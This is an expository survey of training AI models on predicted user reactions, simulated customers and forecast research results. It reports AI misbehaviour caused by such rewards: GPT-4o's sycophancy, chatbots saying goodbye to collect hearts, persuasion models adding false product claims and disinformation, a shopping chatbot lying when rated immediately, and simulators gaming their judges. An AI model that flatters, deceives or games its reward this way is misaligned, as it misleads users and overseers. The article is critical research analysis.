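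Part of the problem disappears when a trainer compares several replies to the same message. If the customer is equally likely to react to all of them, the best-liked reply still gets the highest score. The problem remains when a reply itself makes people more likely to react, as farewells did at Meta.

### Chai's thirty-day test

An early large test of response models came from Chai, an app on which people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) left the chatbot unchanged but had it write several candidate replies to each message, usually four, and used a small response model to choose which one to show.

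An experiment compared three response models trained on Chai's logs. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen. Each was used with a separate group of new users for thirty days, and another group had no response model.

| What the response model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
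|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

All three models predicted something that happens within minutes, and all three raised retention a month later. But the model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, and the gap between the first two retention figures is larger than their margins of error (about 4.5 points each). A company comparing those two models by conversation length, which it could measure the same day, would have picked the one that raised retention less.

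The chatbot was weak by current standards, and Chai used the response models only to choose among finished replies. Meta went further and trained a chatbot on the scores.

### Meta's model of hearts

Han and colleagues trained P[Love] on a million examples to predict whether a user will put a heart on a reply. Each example contained up to ten turns of a conversation with the Meta AI chatbot, the user's latest message, the reply, and whether the user gave it a heart. Since only about 0.1% of real messages get a heart, they raised the share to 10% in the training data. This made the scores much too high as probabilities, averaging 2.2% for the ordinary chatbot, or about 22 times the real rate. The inflation doesn't affect the ranking of replies to the same message.

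On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an AUC of 0.85. Like the figures for the judges of agent work, this one pools different conversations. Han and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on only one reply per prompt can learn to compare replies to the same prompt. They removed one reply from each pair in a public dataset and trained on the rest. Accuracy at picking the better reply fell by only about 3%.

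This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real task. Every prompt in the dataset had one good and one bad reply, and one of the two was kept at random, so the prompt alone could not predict the label. In Meta's logs, the user and the topic may explain most of the hearts.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and differed only in the weight on P[Love]. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

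| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The P[Love] scores rose by 18% and 33%, within the 95% intervals for the real increases (1% to 19% and 19% to 37%, respectively). So P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well after training against it, at least at these weights. That fits its earlier correlation of 0.95 with live heart rates.

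The drawbacks appeared in qualities that hearts don't measure. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, though these percentages mean little because the scores have an arbitrary zero point. On the helpfulness model's scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the ordinary chatbot's reply about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but not severe loss. P[Love] was also poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests that the chatbot should refuse.

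In the logs, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one to the last message of a pleasant conversation. Both trained versions therefore learned to end conversations, and they asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye, then said it again after each further message.

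However, farewells can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. If the added farewells still drew hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about two of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Han and colleagues give no retention figures for the three versions, so the study doesn't show whether the cheerful ones kept more users. They linked hearts to retention by comparing users, adjusting for how much each used the chatbot on the first day. They suspect that the farewells may have won quick approval but reduced later engagement. Several other quick reactions were about as predictable as hearts, but retention is harder to predict because one reply among hundreds has little effect on whether somebody is still using a chatbot two weeks later.

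### A later Meta team keeps its annotators

Another Meta group, which builds the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, made less use of response models. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried predicting five kinds of behaviour: continuing the chat within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up, but used them only to select training examples. The main reward still came from a model of annotators' preferences, because the user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

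Seven of the eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long randomised tests. The exception, version 12, had the best predicted result. On prompts from real users, the preference model favoured its replies over the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testers, the model favoured version 12's replies only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation.

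In version 12, a model of raters failed, so the failure doesn't count against response models in particular. It does show why checks on real users are worthwhile, since the preference model also became outdated quickly. Trained on annotations up to one date, it picked the preferred reply in later batches of live chats only 50% to 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. After training on a new batch, it reached 63% to 67% on that batch.

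### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Reinforcement learning requires scores for new replies that no user has rated, so this reward presumably came from a model fitted to past ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy because people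 sometimes favour agreeable replies. Changes to memory and fresher training data may also have contributed, and OpenAI describes no experiment that separates their effects from that of the ratings.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good. But the tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they missed the same problem that the new reward missed. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well.

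In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps users depends largely on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. The news site The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT to increase interaction, and that the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. If the measure were return visits, even a perfect forecast would reward a chatbot for encouraging dependence, because a lonely user who comes to depend on it returns every day.

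### Negotiating hotel prices

A sale or a signed agreement is closer than a heart to what a company wants. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel service, to persuade hotel managers to lower their room prices.

Its reward didn't predict whether a hotel would agree. The main part was a preference model trained on 6,632 examples, many of them annotated by language experts or by people who do this job. A language-model judge and a set of fixed rules then scaled that score up or down. If R is the preference score and E the combined verdict of judge and rules, limited to between −100 and 100, the reward is

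R × (1 + E/100) when R is positive, and R × (1 − E/100) when R is negative.

A good reply with a score of 2 therefore earns 3 if E is 50 and 1 if E is −50. The scaling keeps the judge from dominating the reward, but it also limits the penalty for breaking a rule. A persuasive reply that breaks one can have its reward cut to zero, but not below.

In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the share of hotels that answered the agent's opening message rose from 46.7% to 58.9%. The share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.3% to 25.3%, which Zeng and colleagues describe as comparable to human negotiators. Both results were available when the negotiation ended, and there is no later measurement of whether, for example, the hotels kept to the lower prices or went on working with Fliggy.

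The comparison was with Fliggy's older system, which classified what the manager wanted, so the gain reflects both the modern language model and the reward. Other versions of the same model, trained with more common methods, didn't meet the company's requirements for a live test. In an offline comparison of 30 conversations, three experts gave the agent 4.63 out of 5, the best alternative 4.30 and the untrained model 3.43. These scores suggest the reward helped, but the experts rated the quality of the dialogue, not whether hotels would agree.

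### Selling to website visitors

Tannenbaum's sales agent, Javo, learned more directly from what customers did. Part of its training used 190,000 pairs of messages from similar points in real conversations. In each pair, one message came just before an early signal and the other came before the customer stalled or left, and the training favoured the first. The early signal therefore acted as the reward, without a separate response model.

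The five-month trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to groups, including one with no agent and one served by GPT-5.2 through the same chat window as Javo, with the same tools and rules. Among visitors who wrote at least one message, Javo's conversion rate (the share who went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead) was 21.6% higher than GPT-5.2's (95% interval 16.9% to 26.3%). On 20 sites with human sales staff, 11.26% of those who chatted with Javo converted, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Javo cost $0.06 per conversation and the staff cost $3.40.

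The training on customers' responses probably accounts for part of this. In an offline benchmark with simulated buyers, the original model scored 5.73 out of 10. Training it to imitate human sellers raised the score to 6.51, and adding the pairs raised it to 7.13. A final set of examples about obeying shop policy lowered the score to 7.01, but greatly improved the model's results on a separate test of following instructions in a shop.

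Returns and cancellations were no higher with the agent than without one, which is some evidence against pushy selling. But Tannenbaum founded the company that sells Javo, reports no independent review, and did not measure repeat purchases or customer lifetime value. A version of the paper dated 20 October gives the final results, but the period for counting refunds ran until 30 October.

Two of the revenue figures are also hard to reconcile, which makes the revenue results harder to believe than the conversion results. Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, which implies that adding GPT-5.2 to a site cut revenue per visitor by about 6%. Only 8% of visitors wrote to either agent, and everyone else saw identical pages, so that 8% would have to account for the whole difference.

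Tannenbaum also cites an older field experiment, by Luo and colleagues, in which chatbots persuaded people to renew loans as effectively as proficient human workers. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. A response model trained on those records would reward an agent for hiding that it is a machine. In the Javo trial, the chat window identified the assistant as an AI to every visitor, so disclosure did not depend on the model.

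## Simulated users as a source of reward

A response model fitted to logs can score a new reply, but the agent still needs conversations to practise in, and each real customer takes part in only one. A user simulator can start four conversations from the same complaint, for example, so that the agent can try four approaches.

A simulator can write the customer's messages, report how satisfied the customer is at the end, and simulate what the customer does over the following weeks. If it only writes messages, the reward can come from elsewhere, such as a check that the invoices exported. The simulator becomes an outcome predictor when the reward depends on the satisfaction it reports or the later behavior it simulates.

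### From a customer profile to a reward

The trainer starts with a profile of the customer, often based on a real conversation. In *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts a profile and uses it to act out the conversation again. Another model compares the new conversation with the original and corrects the profile, and these steps repeat several times.

Suppose the profile describes the office manager of a small building firm. She needs the March invoices for her accountant by Friday, writes short messages, and has a quote from a competitor that she won't mention unless asked. The agent sees only her first message, "export broken again".

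In one attempt, the agent apologises and falsely says that a new export tool will arrive next week. The simulated manager replies "ok great" and leaves. In another, the agent asks which month fails, and she answers "march". The agent then finds the damaged invoice and sends her a working file, and she replies "got it".

If the reward is her rating at the end, she might give the false promise 5 out of 5 and the repair 4. Subtracting the average gives the promise an advantage of +0.5 and the repair −0.5, so training reinforces the promise.

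The trainer could instead simulate the next ninety days ten times for each attempt, specifying that no new tool exists. If the customer renews in five of the ten simulations after the promise and eight of the ten after the repair, the advantages are −0.15 and +0.15, and training reinforces the repair. The difference of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.20. Running a hundred simulations per attempt would reduce that to 0.06, but it wouldn't correct errors in how the simulator models customers' reasons for renewing.

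### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

The best-known method of this kind, *CollabLLM*, simulates only a few messages ahead. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that ordinary training discourages a model from asking questions, because it scores each reply on its own and a question doesn't solve anything until the user answers it.

They therefore have GPT-4o-mini play the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and continue the conversation after the reply. The reward is the average, over these continuations, of

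task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement.

Task success compares the final product with a reference answer, and a language-model judge scores engagement from 0 to 1. Length is the amount of text in the conversation, and λ sets the weight of the length penalty. Here the simulator helps predict an outcome, but only one a few turns away.

In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one immediately and, without asking, made it delete common words such as "the". The trained model first asked what the user wanted. A judge of helpfulness preferred the immediate program. Both replies scored zero for immediate task success, because the program was wrong and the question contained no program. The question received a much higher reward when task success was measured two or three turns ahead.

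Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and tested it on 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Of the people who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% for the original. Only about a third of the participants used each assistant, so these figures have wide margins of error.

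The trained model also asked for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions it hadn't trained on, it did so for 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also for 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant several times, with the same judges and method, and changed only the simulated user. Some simulators were ordinary language models told to act like a user, and another was a model they had trained on real users' messages to chatbots. The simulators only wrote messages, and two other language models scored each finished conversation.

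They then compared each trained assistant with the untrained one, both on benchmark tasks taken from real conversations and in a study where 283 people chose between two assistants' replies while writing a document.

| Simulated user during training | Win rate on benchmark tasks | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-played | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-played, with real opening messages | 59.9% | – |
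| Role-played, with varied personalities | 61.3% | – |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| The same, with a larger model | 75.0% | – |

Training with the simplest role-played user made no detectable difference to people (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), although the training reward, the assistant's score with that simulated user, rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

Using a larger model to simulate the user didn't help significantly, presumably because its writing was more fluent but no more like a real user's. The realistic simulator helped most in open-ended work such as creative writing, and made no significant difference in maths or coding.

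These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-played user and did help people with the same kinds of writing. The reward may explain the difference, since CollabLLM directly rewarded short, engaging conversations, while Suh and colleagues' judges scored response quality. But this is only a guess, because the assistants, the simulators' instructions and the ways of collecting ratings also differed.

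In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) put more work into the simulator before training the agent. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on human conversations, including some in which users had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits of real users, such as adding requirements late or not answering a clarifying question. After that, they froze the simulator and trained an agent to complete tasks with it.

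Across eight environments, this agent scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. It also did better with each of nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with.

In these runs, the simulator wrote the user's messages and the reward came from the task. Phan and colleagues then used the simulator's reactions in training too. After each of the agent's replies, the simulator produced a private thought as well as a message, and a coaching model used both to write a note on how the reply could have been better. Training gave more weight to the words in the reply that the agent would have been more likely to write had it seen the note. This raised the average score to 31.1, which suggests that a simulated user's reactions can add useful detail to a reward for the whole task.

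However, all nine test users were language models, and an assistant that does well with unfamiliar simulators may not do well with people. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the assistant trained with the simplest role-played user improved from 60.9 to 72.9 with the realistic simulator, which it hadn't trained with, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

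In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and try something else when the agent made a mistake. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. When Zhou and colleagues told a smaller model about these differences and asked it to act more like a person, some of its habits improved, but it resembled people less overall.

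Phan and colleagues report an even larger gap, with success rates of 82% to 84% when leading models play the customer and 63.6% when people do. But they used a GPT-5.5 agent, and 63.6% is exactly the rate that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of their gap comes from comparing a newer agent with an older one.

GPT-5.1's ratings were also too favourable. On short scales, it rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher on average than people did for the same conversations, a gap of 55% of the scale. It rated willingness to use the agent again, the measure closest to a renewal, 0.83 points higher.

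If every rating were off by the same amount, the error would cancel within a group. But Zhou and colleagues report average differences and errors, and these measures aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5.1 could correctly rank four conversations with the same customer.

An automatic check of the task can't simply replace these ratings. Of the conversations that failed the benchmark's check, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither measure is clearly right, because the check can reject an acceptable solution, and a customer who thinks a refund went through can't see what the agent entered in the database.

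Errors can also vary with the task and the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks on which GPT-4o, playing both agent and customer, had succeeded in between none and all of five runs. The simulated runs had an average success rate of 50% by design, and the agent's average was 45.2% when American participants played the customer. But the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where every simulated run had failed, and with only 39.0% on those where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded.

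Chance explains some of the first difference, since a task with a 20% success rate will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The second difference is harder to explain by chance, although there were only three tasks at each level.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. A company that trains an agent on such simulated customers could see the agent's reward rise while the agent still serves some real customers poorly.

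### Sounding human and deciding like a human

One way to make a simulator more realistic is to train it until a judge can't tell it from a real person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show a language-model judge a user's past messages and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. The judge gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The simulator's reward is

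(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

Because of the cap at 5, the simulator gets no extra reward for seeming much more human than the real person, a form of reward hacking that occurred in early experiments. When people took the same test, they chose the simulated message over the real one 57% of the time in chatbot conversations and 50% of the time in Reddit discussions. Random guessing would give 50%.

This result is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a message can sound right and still differ in meaning from what the person said. On a separate set of dialogues, the simulator's messages scored only 0.32 out of 1 for similarity to the real user's. Some difference is expected, because the same person could reasonably say many things.

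The problem is worse for predicting renewals, because customers who renew and customers who cancel may both end a conversation with "ok thanks". A simulator could write that message perfectly and still predict a 90% renewal rate after every reply, when the true rates are 84% after one reply and 80% after another. It would pass the test but give the agent no training signal.

The judge also evaluates only one message at a time. If four in five customers accept an apology and the fifth complains, a simulator that always accepts would look human every time, but an agent trained with it would never encounter a customer who complains.

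Realism can also conflict with sticking to the customer's goal. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, found that language models told to play a user mostly conveyed what the user wanted but sounded artificial, while models trained on real messages sounded natural but left out requirements. They trained their own simulator with rewards for both conveying the goal and sounding natural. They counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, had no obvious faults and passed as human on at least one of three detectors. Their simulator produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

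The detector that supplied the reward for naturalness had to be retrained repeatedly. With a fixed detector, the simulator learned to satisfy it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns.

There is less evidence on whether simulated people make the same decisions as real ones. Seshadri and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found that simulated shoppers took substantially different steps from real shoppers in online sessions. More encouragingly, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the effects measured in 70 survey experiments with a correlation of 0.85. That is close to what a trainer needs, because it measures how well a model predicts changes in people's answers when the message changes. But people answering a survey don't have to spend money, as they do when they renew a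 subscription.

### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou used simulated choices to train two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. One method trained the model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. The other also trained it to predict the reasons they gave.

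The trained models usually won more often. For example, after training with reasons, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time. GPT-4o also found more harmful content in the trained models' output for nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one case, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The untrained model had left out the material.

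Some of the headline figures make the trade-off look clearer than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised the win rate by 6.3 percentage points increased misleading pitches by 5.7%. The other method increased them by 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024.

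The strongest evidence of harm is in Qwen's social media posts. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts, while the win rate rose by 7.5 points. For Llama's posts, the share with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, while the win rate rose by 2.4 points.

The fault could lie in the simulator or in the goal. If the simulated buyers were unusually gullible, better simulators would help. El and Zou asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and they chose the trained Llama model's 520 times out of 925 (56.2%). The simulated buyers chose it 55.9% of the time, so on average the simulator predicted people's stated choices very well.

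This suggests that the problem is the goal rather than the simulator. Both real and simulated buyers chose from the description alone and never received the product. If people prefer a case described as silicone, a perfect simulation of their choices will reward that description even when it is false. The simulator could still be at fault, because the human test pooled all the pitches and few of them were misleading. A direct test would compare how often real and simulated buyers choose a misleading pitch over an honest one for the same product.

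The misleading claims also contributed little to the higher win rates. Even if each extra misleading sales pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, they would have added only about 0.2 of Llama's 5.9 points. A company could therefore reject the pitches that such a check flags and keep nearly all the gain. Milder exaggeration that the check misses may have contributed more.

### Asking for the rating after the consequences

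*RLHS* changes the goal by delaying the evaluator's rating. In its main experiments, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants a particular feature, such as an 8K television. The chatbot can see a table of three products and their features, but the shopper can't. A larger Llama model plays the shopper, decides whether to buy and rates the advice. It gives the rating immediately in ordinary training, but in hindsight simulation it first learns whether the product has the feature.

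The shopper's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose no television in the shop is 8K, but the chatbot says that one is, and the shopper is 90% sure that this is true. If it would also be the cheapest, buying it seems to be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

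compared with 0 after honest advice to buy nothing. A rating given at once therefore favours the lie. Once the shopper learns the truth, the purchase is worth −1 and honest advice is better. The chatbot can change what the shopper believes but not what is in the table.

In simulation, ordinary training raised the shopper's satisfaction, but true utility fell below zero. Training with hindsight simulation raised both. Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two trained chatbots. They rated the advice, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the advice again. Buyers could then return the product, as a measure of regret.

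| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that surveyed customers only at the end of the conversation would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. The participants weren't spending their own money, and the study assigned their requirements, but the difference in results was large.

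The paper argues that the method works even if the simulated consequences contain errors, because the chatbot's words can't influence those errors. This is right about deception, since the chatbot gains nothing by deceiving the shopper. But it can still learn to exploit a mistake in the simulation. If simulated customers nearly always renew after receiving a credit and real ones don't, the support agent will learn to give away credits without deceiving anyone.

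The shopping experiment avoided this problem because the table determined whether a product was suitable. A support company also knows some of the relevant facts, such as whether a promised feature exists or when a credit expires, and could give them to the simulator before asking for a rating. It can't look up whether the office manager will renew, so it would have to estimate that from past renewals.

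## Predicted research results as reward for AI scientist agents

A research agent proposes an idea, writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and uses the result to decide what to try next. Running every experiment while training the agent would be expensive. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that testing one change to the training of a small language model takes about 45 hours on a B200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. An ordinary reinforcement-learning run would need 25,600 such tests, which would cost more than $16 million.

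### Four targets

Trainers who want to avoid that cost have chosen four different things to predict.

| What the reward predicts | Typical wait for the real result | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The score a program will get | Minutes to hours | A grading program |
| Which of two ideas will work better | Days to weeks | Experiments, which also depend on how well someone implements each idea |
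| What reviewers will say | Weeks to months | Expert opinion |
| Later influence | Years | Citations or later papers |

Results that take longer to arrive are mostly also less objective. Citations are a partial exception because anyone can count them, but a high count may reflect a fashionable topic as much as a good idea.

### Predicting a program's score

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine-learning competitions, and the results of running each one. Given a new program, a description of the data, the installed software and the time limit, the model predicts what the program will print, including any error message, and its score on validation data.

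On 1,700 new programs, the predictor's output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best prompted general-purpose model. The predictor caught all the syntax errors, which are visible in the code, and did worst on programs that ran out of time.

Ko and colleagues removed exact and near duplicates of the test programs from the training data, but training and testing used the same competitions. On three competitions the model had never seen, its accuracy was 53.3%, against 42.1% for the best prompted model, so most of its lead came from familiarity with the competitions. This reliance is a drawback for new research questions, but not for a trainer whose agent will work on the same tasks for months.

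The predicted validation score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of programs, compared with 55.2% for copying a typical score from the same competition. However, 5% is a wide margin for a reward. If four attempts would reach accuracies of 90%, 91%, 92% and 93%, a model that predicts 91% for all four would count as correct every time, but every advantage would be zero.

Ko and colleagues used the predictions to choose which of four candidate programs to run, not to train an agent. In 12-hour searches, the best selection method raised the average leaderboard percentile from 45.4 to 52.1, a gain of 6.7 with a standard error of 2.5. They then let the agent skip running a program when the model was confident in its prediction, unless that program had the best predicted score so far. This cut execution time by 30% to 40% with little change in results.

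### Predicting which idea will work better

An idea is harder to judge than a program because many of the details that determine the result don't exist yet. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a chatbot's safety training, and tested whether a model could predict which idea had won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. The resulting system chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the fine-tuning.

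The untuned model did better than random guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe its result as no better. They showed each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%. If the untuned model contradicted itself on a quarter of the pairs, it was right on about 69% of the others.

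Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cut-off in June 2024, and the search tool returned only papers from before that date. For a stricter test, Wen and colleagues used 35 unpublished ideas, about half from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103.4 hours implementing each one. Removing ties left 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with an existing method, and the fine-tuned system was right on 63.6% of them.

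That is 21 pairs out of 33, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%, so the result could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues report no results for humans or an untuned model on these pairs. They compared the system with human experts on 45 published pairs on language-processing topics, where the system got 64.4% right and a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs.

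They suggest using the system as a reward model, but one of their checks shows a risk. The system was right 80.6% of the time when the winning idea was the more specialised of the two, with mechanisms tailored to a particular problem, but 62.0% of the time when it wasn't. An agent trained on these predictions could therefore raise its reward by making every idea sound more specialised.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used results from public leaderboards to predict which of two ideas would do better on one named benchmark. Their 8-billion-parameter model was 77.1% accurate on new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, under the same rule of showing each pair in both orders. Its accuracy was about 85% when the two results were far apart and 71% when they were close. Ideas that one policy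 proposes for the same question will often have close results.

No idea appeared in both their training and test sets, but the test ideas were about as old as the training ideas, so the original model may already have been trained on the papers that reported the results. A second test used only results from 2024 or later, in other fields such as speech synthesis. The same model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%. The new fields probably explain some of the fall. Both models came out in 2025, so they could have been trained on some of these papers too. On Wen and colleagues' test set, the best version of the small model got 67.5%, well above the untuned GPT-4.1 but below the fine-tuned one.

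*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most convincing evidence. It uses 2,653 results from the team's own experiments, which took 171,862 GPU-hours, so the predictor couldn't have memorised the answers from published papers. The experiments covered nine research settings, including training small language models from scratch, teaching a model mathematics and making a model run faster. In each setting, the predictor estimated how much each proposed change would improve on a shared starting point, which is close to the comparison that a group-relative reward needs.

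The predictor was Claude Opus 5, with past results in its prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well it ranked new changes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a useless one. Past results from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77 across five settings. In another group of five settings, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when the past results came only from other settings and excluded near duplicates of the test changes.

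When the task was to pick three of 16 changes to run, records from other settings halved the average loss from missing the best one. But all five settings in this part of the study involved training similar small language models from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between fields.

Results from other settings can also mislead. In most of the records, variants of the Muon optimiser had improved the model, but nanochat, one of the test settings, already used Muon. A simple method that copied results from similar changes predicted that one variant would improve performance by 0.018, but it worsened performance by 0.036. Claude, without any records, predicted a worsening of 0.035, presumably because it could see that the starting recipe already used Muon.

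Access to past results mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 language models ranked changes better with past results (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62). A trainer who must choose between a better judge and a few hundred more real results should probably collect the results.

### Ideas that look better than they work

Asking experts to rate an idea is faster than running it, but their first impressions can favour the wrong ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before the work and again afterwards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes in the average scores:

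| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective (6.00 against 4.83). Afterwards, they rated the AI ideas lower (4.13 against 4.78), though this difference wasn't statistically significant. A reward model that perfectly predicted the reviewers' first scores would have pushed an agent toward the AI ideas.

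Selection may explain part of the fall. The AI system started with 4,000 rough ideas per topic, discarded some, and used a language model to rank the rest in a tournament. The winning ideas tend to look better than they are, and some of the features that impress the language model may also impress human reviewers. Training on predicted ratings would apply the same selection far more strongly.

*TIGER* (2026) trains an agent on the predicted taste of one researcher. Another model rewrites each idea in neutral language before it is scored, so that persuasive wording alone does not raise the score. *TIGER* also subtracts penalties for faults such as repeating existing work. Rewriting is a sensible precaution whenever a judge reads the agent's own description of its work. But the main score still predicts what the researcher will like, and the researcher may like ideas that do not work.

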